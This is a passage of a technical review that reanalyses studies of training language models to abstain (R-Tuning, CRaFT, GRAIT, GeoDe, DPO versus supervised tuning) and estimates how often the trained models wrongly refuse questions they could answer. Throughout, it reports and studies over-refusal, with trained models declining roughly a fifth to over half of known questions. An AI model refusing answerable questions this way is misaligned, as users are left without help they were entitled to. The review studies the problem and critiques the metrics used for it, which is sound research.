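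That remainder is larger than the known share, so it gives no useful upper bound on the false abstention rate. The subtraction does show a total loss of at least 8.72 points, meaning the model no longer correctly answered at least 35% of the known questions. The equivalent minimum on TriviaQA was 37%, so the loss may have been similar on questions from a source the model had not trained on.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) got a very different result with the same starting model in *Refine Knowledge of Large Language Models via Adaptive Contrastive Learning*, where they ran their own supervised training as a baseline. Their Llama model answered 32.8% of Natural Questions correctly and rightly refused only 27.5%. Their test labels are probably almost the same as those of Cheng and colleagues, because the two studies' results for an untrained model with a refusal prompt agree to within 0.4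 points. If so, the trained model answered more questions correctly than the starting model had known, and the subtraction gives no floor.

After supervised training, Li and colleagues' Mistral-7B-Instruct model answered 4.8% of Natural Questions correctly. Before training, it answered 23.6% correctly with a prompt that allowed refusals, so it lost at least about 80% of those correct answers. Because two models in one study can differ this much, the 35% floor may not be typical of supervised training on unfamiliar questions.

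ALCUNA, the third test set, cannot measure false abstentions. Its questions are about invented entities, made by altering the attributes of real ones. No model could have learned the answers, so there are no known questions from which to calculate a false abstention rate. The supervised model refused 98.01% of the 8,857 questions that Cheng and colleagues used, but a model that refused every question would score 100%. Tested only on ALCUNA, the supervised model would seem nearly perfect, although it refused more than two fifths of the TriviaQA questions it reliably knew.

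### Later studies that sample repeatedly

Later studies with the same four groups often publish only the shares answered correctly and rightly refused. Those two shares and the known share still give two limits:

Minimum loss of known questions = (known share − correct share) ÷ known share

Maximum false abstention rate = (100% − correct share − rightly refused share) ÷ known share

The minimum loss includes known questions that the trained model answers wrongly, so the false abstention rate can be lower than the minimum loss. The first row of the table shows the results of applying both formulas to the TriviaQA results above, where the actual false abstention rate is 43%.

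| Supervised model and test | Known | Correct | Rightly refused | Minimum loss | Maximum false abstention rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, Llama 2 7B, TriviaQA | 45.05% | 28.57% | 46.19% | 37% | 56% |
| Li and colleagues, Llama 2 7B, TriviaQA | 45.05% (inferred) | 28.0% | 45.2% | 38% | 59% |
| Song and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5 7B, image questions | 60% | 34.4% | 32.7% | 43% | 55% |
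| Song and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5 13B, image questions | 60% | 34.4% | 39.1% | 43% | 44% |

In the second row, Li and colleagues used the same 11,313 test questions but only two passes over the training data, and both of their published shares are within about one point of those in the first row. This makes the 43% seem less likely to be an accident of one training run, though the wrong refusals themselves remain unpublished.

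The image results look similar but need more caution. Song and colleagues also drew ten answers per question, and counted a question as known if at least seven were correct. This rule classed 60% of the test questions as known, but the untrained 7B model answered only 45.8% correctly in the test itself, and the untrained 13B model 49.9%, so both missed some "known" questions. After supervised training, the 7B model lost at least 25% of the correct answers it had given in the test before training, and the 13B model lost at least 31%.

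Li and colleagues report enough to estimate the share of questions wrongly refused on one other test, a sample of 1,000 questions from RAG-Bench, which combines three question sets including TriviaQA and Natural Questions. Without retrieved documents, their supervised Llama model refused about 10% of the questions but rightly refused only 1.9%. It therefore wrongly refused about 8% of the questions, which is four out of every five refusals. They do not report the share of known questions in this sample, but the false abstention rate would be about 8% if nearly every question was known, and higher if fewer were.

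Some studies sample several answers to each question but publish scores that cannot be converted into a rate of wrong refusals. *Purging the Gray Zone* (An, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tried a training variant that draws ten answers and discards every question that gets both right and wrong ones. It reports F1 scores, which combine wrong refusals with other errors.

*What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) trained Llama 3.2 3B to add an "I don't know" marker after answers to questions it did not know. With R-Tuning, the model added the marker to 50.2% of its correct answers on HaluEval, a general question set, 75.3% on medical exam questions and 44.4% on science questions. The paper's own method, which gives a question more weight in training the more often the model answered it correctly in five samples, reduced these figures to 11.4%, 21.6% and 3.7%.

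These are shares of the trained model's correct answers, not of the questions it knew beforehand, and many of those answers may have been unreliable. The starting model got only 1.7% of questions in the medical training data right in all five samples, compared with 40.6% in the science data, so doubt about a correct medical answer would often have been justified. The marker also follows the answer, so a user who reads the whole reply still gets the answer.

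*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) measured this more directly by testing refusals on facts that LLaMA-3-8B completed correctly. The researchers separated errors where the model drew strongly on what it had learned about the subject from errors where it drew little on the subject and mostly guessed. They trained the model to refuse 1,000 prompts where it had mostly guessed and to keep answering 1,000 that it had completed correctly.

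The trained model then refused 29.5% of 200 other facts that it had stated correctly. With so few facts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 36%. The model refused 82% of new guesses but only 28% of errors that drew on knowledge of the subject, about the same rate as for correct facts. It had apparently learned to recognise weak recall rather than wrong answers. If so, it could easily refuse a correct fact that it recalls only weakly.

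## What a fall in overall accuracy shows, and what it hides

Many studies of abstention training publish only the total numbers of correct answers, wrong answers and refusals. If the share of correct answers falls, the model may be refusing questions it could have answered, or getting them wrong. If the share stays level, new correct answers may be offsetting such refusals.

### Scores that ignore refused questions

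Zhang, Diao and colleagues published R-Tuning in November 2023. They score its main version, which adds "I am sure" or "I am unsure" to each answer, by accuracy on the questions the model chose to answer and by average precision. To calculate average precision, they rank all the answers from most to least confident, find the share correct up to and including each correct answer, and average those shares. A model scores well on this measure if it is more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones.

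A model can refuse many questions it knows without lowering either score. Suppose a starting model gets 60 of 100 questions right. Two trained models give the same 100 answers in the same order of confidence, but model A is "sure" of the first 60 and model B only of the first 20. The first 20 answers include 18 correct ones, and the first 60 include 54. The starting model got the same 54 questions right and missed the other six.

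| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 60 | 20 |
| Accuracy on answered questions | 54 of 60 (90%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| Average precision | same as B | same as A |
| Known questions declined | 6 of 60 (10%) | 42 of 60 (70%) |

Zhang, Diao and colleagues also tested refusals on three sets of unanswerable questions, such as questions about invented creatures. R-Tuned models refused 87 to 99% of them, while the original models refused at most 28%, even with a prompt that allowed refusals. Like ALCUNA, these sets contain no questions that a model could answer, so models A and B could both score 100%. The test in *Stick to What You Know* adds an equal number of answerable questions, so if a model refuses everything, half its refusals count as wrong.

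### The rates in R-Tuning's appendix

The appendix has results for the variant that replaces the answers to unknown questions with one of 16 expressions of uncertainty. It gives the share of questions the trained model answered, and the starting model's accuracy both on those questions and on the whole test. Together these give the false abstention rate:

False abstention rate = 1 − (answer rate × starting accuracy on answered questions ÷ starting accuracy on all questions)

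One of the tests, ParaRel, asks for simple facts such as a person's citizenship or field of work. The researchers trained on 15 types of fact and tested on new questions of those types and 16 others. The trained LLaMA 7B answered 44.11% of the questions of familiar types. The starting model had got 72.23% of those answered questions right, which is 31.9% of all the familiar-type questions. It had got 37.79% of all the familiar-type questions right, so the false abstention rate is 1 − 31.9/37.79, or 15.7%.

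| ParaRel questions | Model | Correct before | Correct after ordinary tuning | Correct after R-Tuning variant | False abstention rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar types | OpenLLaMA 3B | 36.2% | 60.6% | 37.0% | 11.9% |
| Familiar types | LLaMA 7B | 37.8% | 63.7% | 37.9% | 15.7% |
| Familiar types | LLaMA 13B | 41.5% | 66.5% | 38.3% | 16.8% |
| New types | OpenLLaMA 3B | 30.2% | 38.7% | 18.0% | 36.8% |
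| New types | LLaMA 7B | 34.4% | 43.4% | 19.5% | 48.6% |
| New types | LLaMA 13B | 34.5% | 41.8% | 23.0% | 39.7% |

LLaMA 7B's share of correct answers on the familiar question types barely changed, because training taught it enough new correct answers to offset its refusals of about one in six of the questions it could answer before. The share could have risen further, since ordinary tuning, which uses the recorded answers and no refusals, raised it to 63.7%. The starting models had no chat training, so some of that gain may come from learning how to format an answer.

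On the new types there was less to gain, and the rates are two to three times as high. LLaMA 7B was right on 69.5% of the questions it attempted, twice its starting accuracy, so a user who saw only that figure would still see an improvement.

The same calculation for MMLU gives rates from 37 to 97%, but the highest rates come from models that scored close to the 25% expected from blind guessing. Abstaining was probably right for most of the questions those models were counted as knowing. The rates for LLaMA 13B, 43.0% on familiar subjects and 36.5% on others, deserve more attention, though probably more than a third of its correct answers were also lucky guesses.

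Accuracy on answered questions can also favour the more cautious of two methods. Zhang, Diao and colleagues tried a second method, which adds a stage to ordinary refusal training. In that stage, the loss for each question is either the loss for the correct answer or the loss for an expression of uncertainty, whichever is smaller. They judged this method worse than the first on new types of fact, because LLaMA 13B got only 60.42% of its attempted answers right, compared with 76.13% under the first method. But the model also attempted 55.75% of the questions instead of 30.16%. It therefore answered 33.7% of all questions correctly, almost as many as before training, compared with 23.0% under the first method. It also answered 22.1% wrongly, compared with 7.2%. Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. The researchers conclude that no fine-tuning method can achieve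 both high accuracy and a high answer rate, because the model's knowledge is limited.

### Separating abstentions from lost answers

Zhu, Ma and colleagues published the CRaFT experiments in October 2024. They report the percentages of all questions answered correctly and wrongly, and the rest were refused. They trained on 10,000 examples from TriviaQA for open questions and 5,000 from MMLU for multiple choice. The training data for each refusal-trained model contained four unknown questions for every known one. They used Natural Questions and ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, to test how well the training carries over to other sources.

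Each cell gives the correct share, then the wrong share, in per cent.

| Model and test | Starting model | Ordinary tuning | Standard refusal-aware tuning | CRaFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, TriviaQA | 54.0 / 46.0 | 48.6 / 44.5 | 41.3 / 18.3 | 38.5 / 12.9 |
| Llama 2 7B, Natural Questions | 29.3 / 70.7 | 18.3 / 50.2 | 16.2 / 27.6 | 15.8 / 22.4 |
| Llama 2 7B, MMLU | 45.6 / 52.8 | 46.9 / 53.1 | 44.5 / 39.6 | 43.9 / 36.4 |
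| Llama 2 7B, ARC-Challenge | 53.9 / 46.0 | 54.5 / 45.5 | 55.8 / 38.1 | 54.7 / 35.9 |
| Llama 3 8B, TriviaQA | 66.8 / 33.2 | 55.0 / 38.1 | 45.4 / 13.2 | 43.5 / 10.9 |
| Llama 3 8B, Natural Questions | 40.3 / 59.7 | 21.0 / 48.5 | 17.2 / 25.6 | 19.0 / 27.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, MMLU | 66.8 / 33.1 | 69.5 / 30.5 | 63.9 / 21.6 | 53.3 / 9.6 |
| Llama 3 8B, ARC-Challenge | 80.6 / 19.5 | 80.3 / 19.7 | 79.4 / 16.2 | 74.1 / 12.7 |

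After standard refusal-aware tuning, the share of TriviaQA questions answered correctly fell by 12.7 points for Llama 2 and 21.4 points for Llama 3. Ordinary tuning on the same number of questions, with no refusals in the training data, lowered it by 5.4 and 11.8 points. So around half of the fall happens even without training to refuse. On Natural Questions, ordinary tuning accounts for 84% of the fall in both models.

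This control includes some refusals, because the test prompt allowed "I don't know". Both ordinarily tuned models left about 7% of TriviaQA and about 30% of Natural Questions unanswered. Those refusals alone could explain Llama 2's 5.4-point fall on TriviaQA, but not Llama 3's fall. Even if Llama 3 could have correctly answered every question it left unanswered, it must have lost at least another 4.9 points by giving wrong answers to questions it previously got right.

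*GRAIT* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) provides a cleaner control by repeating the comparison with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. The models given ordinary tuning answered every TriviaQA question. Llama 2's share of correct answers rose slightly, from 54.0% to 55.5%, while Llama 3's fell from 66.8% to 60.0%. Standard refusal-aware tuning brought the shares to 52.2% for Llama 2 and 56.6% for Llama 3. Two thirds of Llama 3's 10.2-point fall therefore also appeared under ordinary tuning, without any refusals.

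Even this control can't isolate the effect of abstentions exactly, because the two models may lose different facts during tuning. The ordinarily tuned model was trained on 10,000 recorded answers, including many it could not have given beforehand, while the refusal-trained model was trained on 2,000 answers and 8,000 refusals.

The totals do set limits on the false abstention rate:

Minimum = (starting correct share − share answered after training) ÷ starting correct share

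Maximum = share refused after training ÷ starting correct share

A negative minimum counts as zero. In the 2024 experiments, after standard tuning, Llama 3 answered 58.6% of TriviaQA questions, rightly or wrongly, and refused 41.4%. It had known 66.8% before tuning, so it refused between 12% and 62% of the questions it had known. For Llama 2, the range is 0 to 75%. A large fall in accuracy is compatible with almost any rate of refusing known questions within these ranges.

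### How the Truthful Helpfulness Score sets the price of an error

A model can lower the share of questions it answers wrongly by refusing more often, but this usually lowers the share it answers correctly too, so neither share alone can rank two models. Zhu, Ma and colleagues replace the two shares with one number, the Truthful Helpfulness Score, which compares the trained model with the starting model.

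Each model is plotted as a point, with its correct share on the horizontal axis and its wrong share on the vertical axis. The origin, the starting model and the trained model form a triangle. The score is the area of this triangle divided by the area it would have if the trained model answered everything correctly. The score is negative if the trained model lies above the line from the origin to the starting model.

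Let c and w be the correct and wrong shares after training, and c₀ and w₀ the shares before. Twice the triangle's area is c × w₀ − w × c₀. For a perfect model, c is 1 and w is 0, so the same expression equals w₀. Dividing one by the other gives:

Score = c − w × (c₀ ÷ w₀)

For Llama 3 on TriviaQA after standard tuning, this is 45.4 − 13.2 × (66.8 ÷ 33.2), or 18.8, the published figure.

A correct answer adds one point to the score, a refusal adds nothing, and a wrong answer subtracts c₀ ÷ w₀ points. For Llama 3 on TriviaQA or MMLU, that penalty is about 2.0, so the model can give up nearly two correct answers for each error it avoids and still improve its score. On ARC-Challenge, where its initial accuracy is 80.6%, it can give up about four. A model that started at 95% accuracy could give up 19.

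Weighting errors this way keeps the score at zero for a model that refuses at random, because it loses correct and wrong answers in their original proportion. Only refusals that pick out errors better than chance can raise the score. The drawback is that the penalty for an error depends on the starting model's accuracy rather than on the harm the error does. In a medical setting, an error may well deserve to cancel out 19 correct answers, but that should be because of the harm it does, not because the starting model was usually right.

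Zhu, Ma and colleagues support their score with invented models that older scores rank badly. Their starting model gets 50 of 100 questions right and 50 wrong. The two trained models in this table have equal correct shares, and the second makes fewer errors:

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, wrong, refused | 30, 20, 50 | 30, 15, 55 |
| Known questions refused | 10 of 50 | 15 of 50 |
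| Honesty score (Yang and colleagues) | 80.0% | 79.4% |
| Truthful Helpfulness Score | 10 | 15 |

The first model gets the higher honesty score, which Zhu, Ma and colleagues regard as a flaw. The second model is indeed better for a user who cares only about the final answers. But it also refuses 30% of the questions the starting model knew, compared with 20% for the first. Its share of correct answers keeps up only because it learned the answers to five new questions. The honesty score reflects the extra false abstentions, but the Truthful Helpfulness Score cannot, because it uses only totals.

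Their objection to a reliability score from earlier work is stronger. That score multiplies the answer rate by one minus the wrong share, then adds the refusal rate multiplied by the correct share. It gives the first model 0.550 and the second 0.548, even though the second model has better totals and the score uses the same totals as the new one.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues argue that no single score is enough for such comparisons. The share of questions answered correctly counts a refusal the same as an error, while the share answered wrongly counts it the same as a correct answer. In their example, one model answers 5% of questions with 99% accuracy, and another answers 80% with 90% accuracy. The first makes far fewer errors, and the second gives far more correct answers. Neither measure shows which model is better at deciding when to abstain, because the second might also reach 99% accuracy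 if it answered only the 5% of questions it was surest of.

### Whether CRaFT reduces false abstentions

CRaFT is meant to reduce over-refusal, which Zhu, Ma and colleagues attribute partly to similar training questions having opposite labels. Models trained with CRaFT have a higher Truthful Helpfulness Score than models given standard tuning in all eight comparisons, but they answer a smaller share of questions correctly in seven. The table shows the change per 100 questions when CRaFT replaces standard tuning. The last column gives the change in the number of correct answers minus the number of wrong ones, so each wrong answer cancels one correct answer.

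| Model and test | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Truthful Helpfulness Score | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, TriviaQA | −2.8 | −5.4 | +3.6 | +2.6 |
| Llama 2 7B, Natural Questions | −0.4 | −5.2 | +1.8 | +4.8 |
| Llama 2 7B, MMLU | −0.6 | −3.2 | +1.2 | +2.6 |
| Llama 2 7B, ARC-Challenge | −1.1 | −2.2 | +1.5 | +1.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, TriviaQA | −1.9 | −2.3 | +2.7 | +0.4 |
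| Llama 3 8B, Natural Questions | +1.8 | +1.9 | +0.5 | −0.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, MMLU | −10.6 | −12.0 | +13.6 | +1.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, ARC-Challenge | −5.3 | −3.5 | +9.2 | −1.8 |

The score rises most for Llama 3 on MMLU, by 13.6 points, where the model refuses 37% of the questions instead of 14.5%. It loses nearly one correct answer for each error it avoids. On ARC-Challenge, Llama 3 loses three correct answers for every two errors it avoids, yet its score still rises by 9.2 points. Llama 2 does better, avoiding at least two errors for each correct answer it loses, except on TriviaQA, where it avoids just under two.

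CRaFT has a lower share of correct answers than standard tuning, most likely because it causes more false abstentions. Its share of wrong answers is also lower, so the missing correct answers did not, on balance, become errors. But the totals don't prove that CRaFT causes more false abstentions, because the possible ranges overlap. For Llama 3 on MMLU, the false abstention rate is between 0 and 22% with standard tuning and between 6 and 56% with CRaFT.

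One partial version of CRaFT looks more like a remedy. It selects training questions by how consistent the model's answers are, but omits the second filter, which drops unknown questions that the model starts to answer better during a trial round of training. On TriviaQA, this version kept 45.2% of answers correct for Llama 2 and 49.1% for Llama 3, each about 4 points more than standard tuning. It also made more errors. For Llama 3, its Truthful Helpfulness Score was 12.8, compared with 18.8 for standard tuning, so anyone choosing by that score would have rejected it even though it kept more correct answers.

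CRaFT is still in use. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) uses it to train models from three families to refuse unknown questions, and selects models partly by how well they still answer open questions.

### Later methods by the same test

GRAIT, from February 2025, also aims to reduce errors without over-refusal. It uses gradients, which show how a training example would change the model's parameters. It picks the unknown questions whose gradients best match the average for learning to refuse. During training, it then gives less weight to examples that would also make the model more likely to refuse known questions. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues judge the result by the Truthful Helpfulness Score.

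Each cell again gives the correct share, then the wrong share.

| Model and test | Standard refusal-aware tuning | CRaFT | GRAIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, TriviaQA | 52.2 / 35.9 | 47.8 / 28.1 | 43.6 / 18.4 |
| Llama 2 7B, Natural Questions | 22.6 / 60.9 | 26.7 / 62.0 | 20.8 / 49.7 |
| Llama 2 7B, MMLU | 44.5 / 39.6 | 43.9 / 36.4 | 43.5 / 27.1 |
| Llama 2 7B, ARC-Challenge | 55.8 / 38.1 | 54.7 / 35.9 | 55.2 / 26.5 |
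| Llama 3 8B, TriviaQA | 56.6 / 28.3 | 57.8 / 27.7 | 55.3 / 18.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, Natural Questions | 25.1 / 74.9 | 27.0 / 57.6 | 21.9 / 38.8 |
| Llama 3 8B, MMLU | 63.9 / 21.6 | 53.3 / 9.6 | 50.4 / 6.9 |
| Llama 3 8B, ARC-Challenge | 79.4 / 16.2 | 74.1 / 12.7 | 70.2 / 8.7 |

GRAIT answers a smaller share of questions correctly than standard tuning in all eight comparisons, and a smaller share than CRaFT in seven. Almost any user would still accept some of these trade-offs. On MMLU, for example, GRAIT with Llama 2 avoids 12.5 errors per 100 questions and loses one correct answer. With Llama 3, it avoids 14.7 errors but loses 13.5 correct answers. GRAIT clearly reduces errors, but these totals provide no evidence that it reduces false abstentions.

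The Natural Questions results for Llama 3 should be read with caution. With standard tuning, the shares of correct and wrong answers add up to 100%, which would mean that the model refused nothing, although it refused 15% of TriviaQA questions. For one of GRAIT's partial versions, the shares on Natural Questions add up to 100.6%.

The choice between LoRA and training all the parameters matters more on TriviaQA than the choice of method. Standard tuning left Llama 3 with 45.4% correct and 41.4% refused when all parameters were trained, and with 56.6% correct and 15.1% refused when LoRA was used. With LoRA, its Truthful Helpfulness Score fell from 18.8 to about zero. The score also drops when the model loses facts to fine-tuning, so a score near zero doesn't necessarily mean that the model refused no better than at random. Measured against the ordinarily tuned LoRA model instead of the starting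 model, the score would be about 14.

Zhu, Jiang and colleagues conclude that over-refusal can be reduced but not eliminated. In their measurements on MMLU, the more strongly an unknown question taught the model to refuse, the more it also pushed the model towards refusing known questions, with a correlation of 0.886.

An and colleagues make a similar admission about GeoDe, their method from April 2026. They train a simple classifier on a model's internal activations to predict whether the model will answer correctly. They then keep only the quarter of training questions farthest from the classifier's dividing line, and use its predictions as labels. One version uses activations from the end of the question, and the other uses activations from the end of the model's answer.

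Their main results are F1 scores, but a test with retrieved documents also gives correct and wrong shares. The documents contained the answer, so the test measures reading more than memory. In the second half of the test, the researchers added related documents that did not contain it. The F1 score for abstentions makes it possible to estimate the correct refusals:

Correct refusals = ½ × F1 × (share refused + share the starting model got wrong)

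The rest of the refusals are false abstentions. After standard tuning on the clean documents, the model refused 27.2% of questions, with an F1 score of 0.525. The starting model had got 28.8% wrong. These figures imply that the tuned model refused 14.7% of questions correctly and 12.5% falsely. The starting model had got 71.2% right, so the false abstention rate is 12.5 out of 71.2, or about 18%.

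| Documents | Method | Correct | Wrong | Estimated false abstention rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Standard tuning | 61.0% | 11.8% | 18% |
| Clean | GeoDe, end of question | 51.5% | 9.2% | 30% |
| Clean | GeoDe, end of answer | 55.8% | 9.2% | 22% |
| With distracting documents | Standard tuning | 50.4% | 15.3% | 24% |
| With distracting documents | GeoDe, end of question | 49.1% | 11.4% | 28% |
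| With distracting documents | GeoDe, end of answer | 53.4% | 13.0% | 21% |

The estimates ignore questions that the model newly answers correctly. Counting them would raise each rate by one to three points. GeoDe falsely abstains more often than standard tuning in three of the four comparisons. In the fourth, the version of GeoDe that reads the end of the answer gives more correct answers, fewer errors and fewer false abstentions than standard tuning.

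Newer starting models still lose correct answers after this training. In the R-Tuning runs by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, the share of questions answered correctly fell by 6 to 19 percentage points across three models and three question sets. To test whether refusing more questions fully explained the drop, the researchers withheld the starting models' least certain answers, judged by how far repeated answers agreed in meaning, until the number of answers matched R-Tuning's. The starting models then made fewer errors in all nine comparisons. Because the number of answers was equal, they also gave more correct answers, so R-Tuning's extra losses came from refusing the wrong questions, answering less well, or both.

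A fall in accuracy can also come almost entirely from abstentions. *DeclineCraft* includes two models trained with Trust-Align, a method that teaches a model to abstain whenever the retrieved documents do not state the answer. Accuracy on answerable questions fell from 49.1% to 22.7% for the 3B model and from 57.9% to 24.5% for the 7B model. On the questions they attempted, both were about as accurate as their starting models.

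The starting models' accuracy on the refused questions is enough to calculate the false abstention rates. The 3B model refused 395 answerable questions, and its starting model had answered 43.2% of them correctly, or about 171. The published percentages imply about 700 answerable questions in total, of which the starting model answered about 344 correctly. The 3B model's false abstention rate is therefore about 50%, and the same calculation gives about 52% for the 7B model. These rates are high partly because the benchmark accepts answers from memory, which Trust-Align teaches a model to withhold.

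## Supervised and preference training compared on the same questions

Preference pairs mark an unnecessary "I don't know" as a mistake, which supervised examples never do. In January 2024, Cheng and colleagues trained Llama-2-7b-chat on the same TriviaQA data with supervised training and with direct preference optimization (DPO). The supervised model refused 43% of the questions it knew. The DPO model probably refused between 20 and 31% of them, but it also refused fewer of the questions it didn't know. Later studies reach different conclusions about whether preference training is better, and in one, DPO removed most of the abstentions that supervised training had taught.

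### What a preference pair adds

A preference pair ranks the correct answer above "I don't know" for a question the model can answer, and "I don't know" above a wrong answer for a question it can't.

Suppose a model answers a known question correctly 20% of the time, says "I don't know" 40% of the time, and gives various wrong answers the other 40%. Supervised training on the correct answer might raise that answer's probability to 35% by lowering only the probability of the wrong answers. The loss falls, but "I don't know" is still the most probable reply, so the model still refuses at temperature 0. With a preference pair that ranks the correct answer above "I don't know", the loss also depends on the probability of "I don't know" and falls further if that probability drops.

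*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) trained Ministral-8B with supervised training and with DPO, a form of preference training, on the same pairs of legal replies. It then measured how often the model scored the better reply above the worse one. On a test with 373 items, the figure rose from 56.8% to 60.3% with supervised training and to 72.7% with DPO. On another with 156 items, it rose from 56.4% to 58.3% with supervised training and to 91.7% with DPO. Both tests favour DPO because they score the quantity DPO optimises, and neither measures how often the models abstain.

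Cheng and colleagues add a supervised term to the usual DPO loss. For one pair, the loss is:

L = −log σ(β × [log(π(y⁺|x) ÷ π_ref(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) ÷ π_ref(y⁻|x))]) − α × (1/T) × log π(y⁺|x)

- x is the question, y⁺ the better reply and y⁻ the worse one.
- π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to reply y.
- π_ref(y|x) is the probability that the frozen reference model gives to the same reply.
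- σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−z), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
- β sets how strongly the loss responds to a change from the reference model. Here it is 0.1.
- α is the weight of the supervised term, here 0.01, and T is the number of tokens in the better reply.

At the start of training, the two models are identical, so both ratios are 1 and the first term is −log 0.5, or 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the correct answer and halves that of "I don't know", the first term falls to 0.626.

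The first term can also fall when the better reply becomes less probable, as long as the worse reply loses probability faster. On unknown questions, the better reply is the fixed refusal sentence, which the model sometimes failed to reproduce without the supervised term. The supervised term counteracts this by rewarding a higher probability for the better reply itself.

### Five methods on the same questions

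Cheng and colleagues compared supervised training with DPO, PPO, best-of-10 sampling and hindsight instruction relabelling. For the relabelling, which uses no preference pairs, they made ten versions of the dataset, with knowledge thresholds from 0.1 to 1.0, and added one in which every reply is a refusal. They put a confidence level before each question to show which version it came from, then ran supervised training on all the versions together. A user can then change the level to get more or fewer refusals without retraining the model.

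The table gives percentages of all questions. The truthful rate is the study's name for correct answers plus right refusals.

| Method | TriviaQA: correct | Rightly refused | Truthful rate | Natural Questions: correct | Rightly refused | Truthful rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, prompted to refuse | 37.36 | 29.58 | 66.93 | 19.75 | 41.72 | 61.47 |
| Supervised | 28.57 | 46.19 | 74.75 | 15.93 | 53.99 | 69.92 |
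| DPO | 39.30 | 38.59 | 77.89 | 20.91 | 45.60 | 66.51 |
| Best-of-10 | 38.37 | 40.59 | 78.96 | 20.55 | 47.40 | 67.95 |
| PPO | 35.90 | 40.57 | 76.47 | 23.13 | 42.08 | 65.21 |
| Hindsight relabelling | 27.36 | 48.55 | 75.91 | 15.40 | 56.90 | 72.30 |

On TriviaQA, DPO produces 10.7 points more correct answers than supervised training but 7.6 points fewer correct refusals, a net gain of about 3 points. On Natural Questions, it produces 5 points more correct answers but 8.4 points fewer correct refusals, a net loss of 3.4 points.

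The study's tables give the share of questions wrongly refused (the false abstention rate) for supervised models only. For DPO, a chart shows the split between wrong refusals and wrong answers but doesn't give the numbers, so the rate can only be estimated. The estimates below assume that each model correctly answers every known question it attempts, and that DPO correctly answers 31.5% of the unknown questions it attempts, which is the supervised model's figure under the first assumption. The upper limit depends on neither assumption.

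| Method, on TriviaQA | Unknown questions refused | False abstention rate | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 84% | 43% (from published shares) | – |
| DPO | 70% | about 24% | 49% |
| Best-of-10 | 74% | about 25% | 47% |
| PPO | 74% | about 30% | 52% |
| Hindsight relabelling | 88% | about 44% | 53% |

If the DPO model correctly answered 20 to 50% of the unknown questions it attempted, its false abstention rate would be 20 to 31%. To match the supervised model's 43%, it would have to answer at least 82% of them correctly, which is unlikely because the starting model had missed each of those questions at least once in ten tries.

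The DPO model had fewer false abstentions but probably gave more wrong answers. The supervised model answered 6% of all questions wrongly, and the same estimate gives about 11% for DPO.

Hindsight relabelling raises the truthful rate on both question sets but leaves false abstentions at about the same level as supervised training. It uses no rejected replies, so this result fits the idea that rejected replies cause the difference in false abstentions between preference and supervised training. However, the preference models also differ from hindsight relabelling in other ways.

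### Better separation or more answers

The TriviaQA result could suggest that DPO separates known from unknown questions better, and the Natural Questions result that it only makes the model answer more. But the model's behaviour changed in much the same way on both:

| DPO compared with supervised training | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of questions known | 45% | 25% |
| Correct answers gained per 100 known questions | 24 | 20 |
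| Right refusals lost per 100 unknown questions | 14 | 11 |

The truthful rate falls on Natural Questions and rises on the other set because Natural Questions contains many more unknown questions. At these rates of gain and loss, DPO raises the truthful rate when more than about 36% of the questions are known. Cheng and colleagues similarly explain the fall on Natural Questions by saying that preference training encourages the model to answer more.

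A model can become more likely to answer without getting better at distinguishing the questions it can answer correctly from those it can't. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study yes-or-no judgements, separates the two. Suppose a model has some level of uncertainty about each question and refuses when that uncertainty exceeds a cut-off. The measure d′ is the gap between the average uncertainty on questions the model can't answer correctly and on those it can, in standard deviations, assuming that both follow normal distributions with the same spread. Moving the cut-off changes how often the model refuses but does not change d′.

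On TriviaQA, the supervised model refused 84% of unknown questions and 43% of known ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.2. The DPO model refused 70% of unknown questions, with a false abstention rate of 20 to 31%, which gives a d′ between 1.0 and 1.4. The DPO model's lower readiness to refuse could therefore explain the whole difference between the two models.

The DPO model separates questions it can answer from those it can't better than the starting model did. Compared with the starting model prompted to refuse, DPO and best-of-10 both give more correct answers and more correct refusals on both question sets. Supervised training gives more correct refusals but fewer correct answers.

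### What else differed between the models

Each preference method started from a supervised model trained on half of the dataset, about 39,000 questions, while the supervised model in the table was trained on all of it. DPO then made a single pass over its preference pairs, with a learning rate 200 times smaller than in supervised training. Some of the extra correct answers might therefore come from less supervised training rather than from the preference pairs. The published tables don't include results for the model trained on half of the dataset without preference training, so we can't tell how many.

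Best-of-10 also has an advantage at test time because it chooses among ten replies, while the other methods generate one. Its truthful rate on TriviaQA is only one point above DPO's, and it takes about ten times as much computation to generate replies. PPO uses the same reward model but generates one reply, and its truthful rate is 2.5 points below Best-of-10's.

The weight of the supervised term matters more than the choice between these methods:

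| Truthful rate on TriviaQA with DPO | α = 0 | α = 0.01 | α = 0.1 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge threshold 1.0 | 66.14% | 77.89% | 76.68% | 75.55% | 75.72% |
| Knowledge threshold 0.5 | 74.28% | 72.39% | 72.06% | 72.31% | 72.08% |

At the stricter threshold, DPO without the supervised term did worse than supervised training and slightly worse than the refusal prompt. Part of the 11.75-point gap may come from the scoring, which searches for a fixed refusal sentence and counts a reworded refusal as a wrong answer. At a threshold of 0.5, where the model reproduced the refusal sentence accurately, adding the supervised term to DPO lowered the truthful rate.

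The 77.89% in this table is also the main test result, so the researchers seem to have compared the weights on the test questions. Choosing the best of the five weights that way makes DPO look slightly better than it is. With a weight of 0.5 or 1, its lead over supervised training shrinks to about one point.

### Reinforcement learning from knowledge feedback

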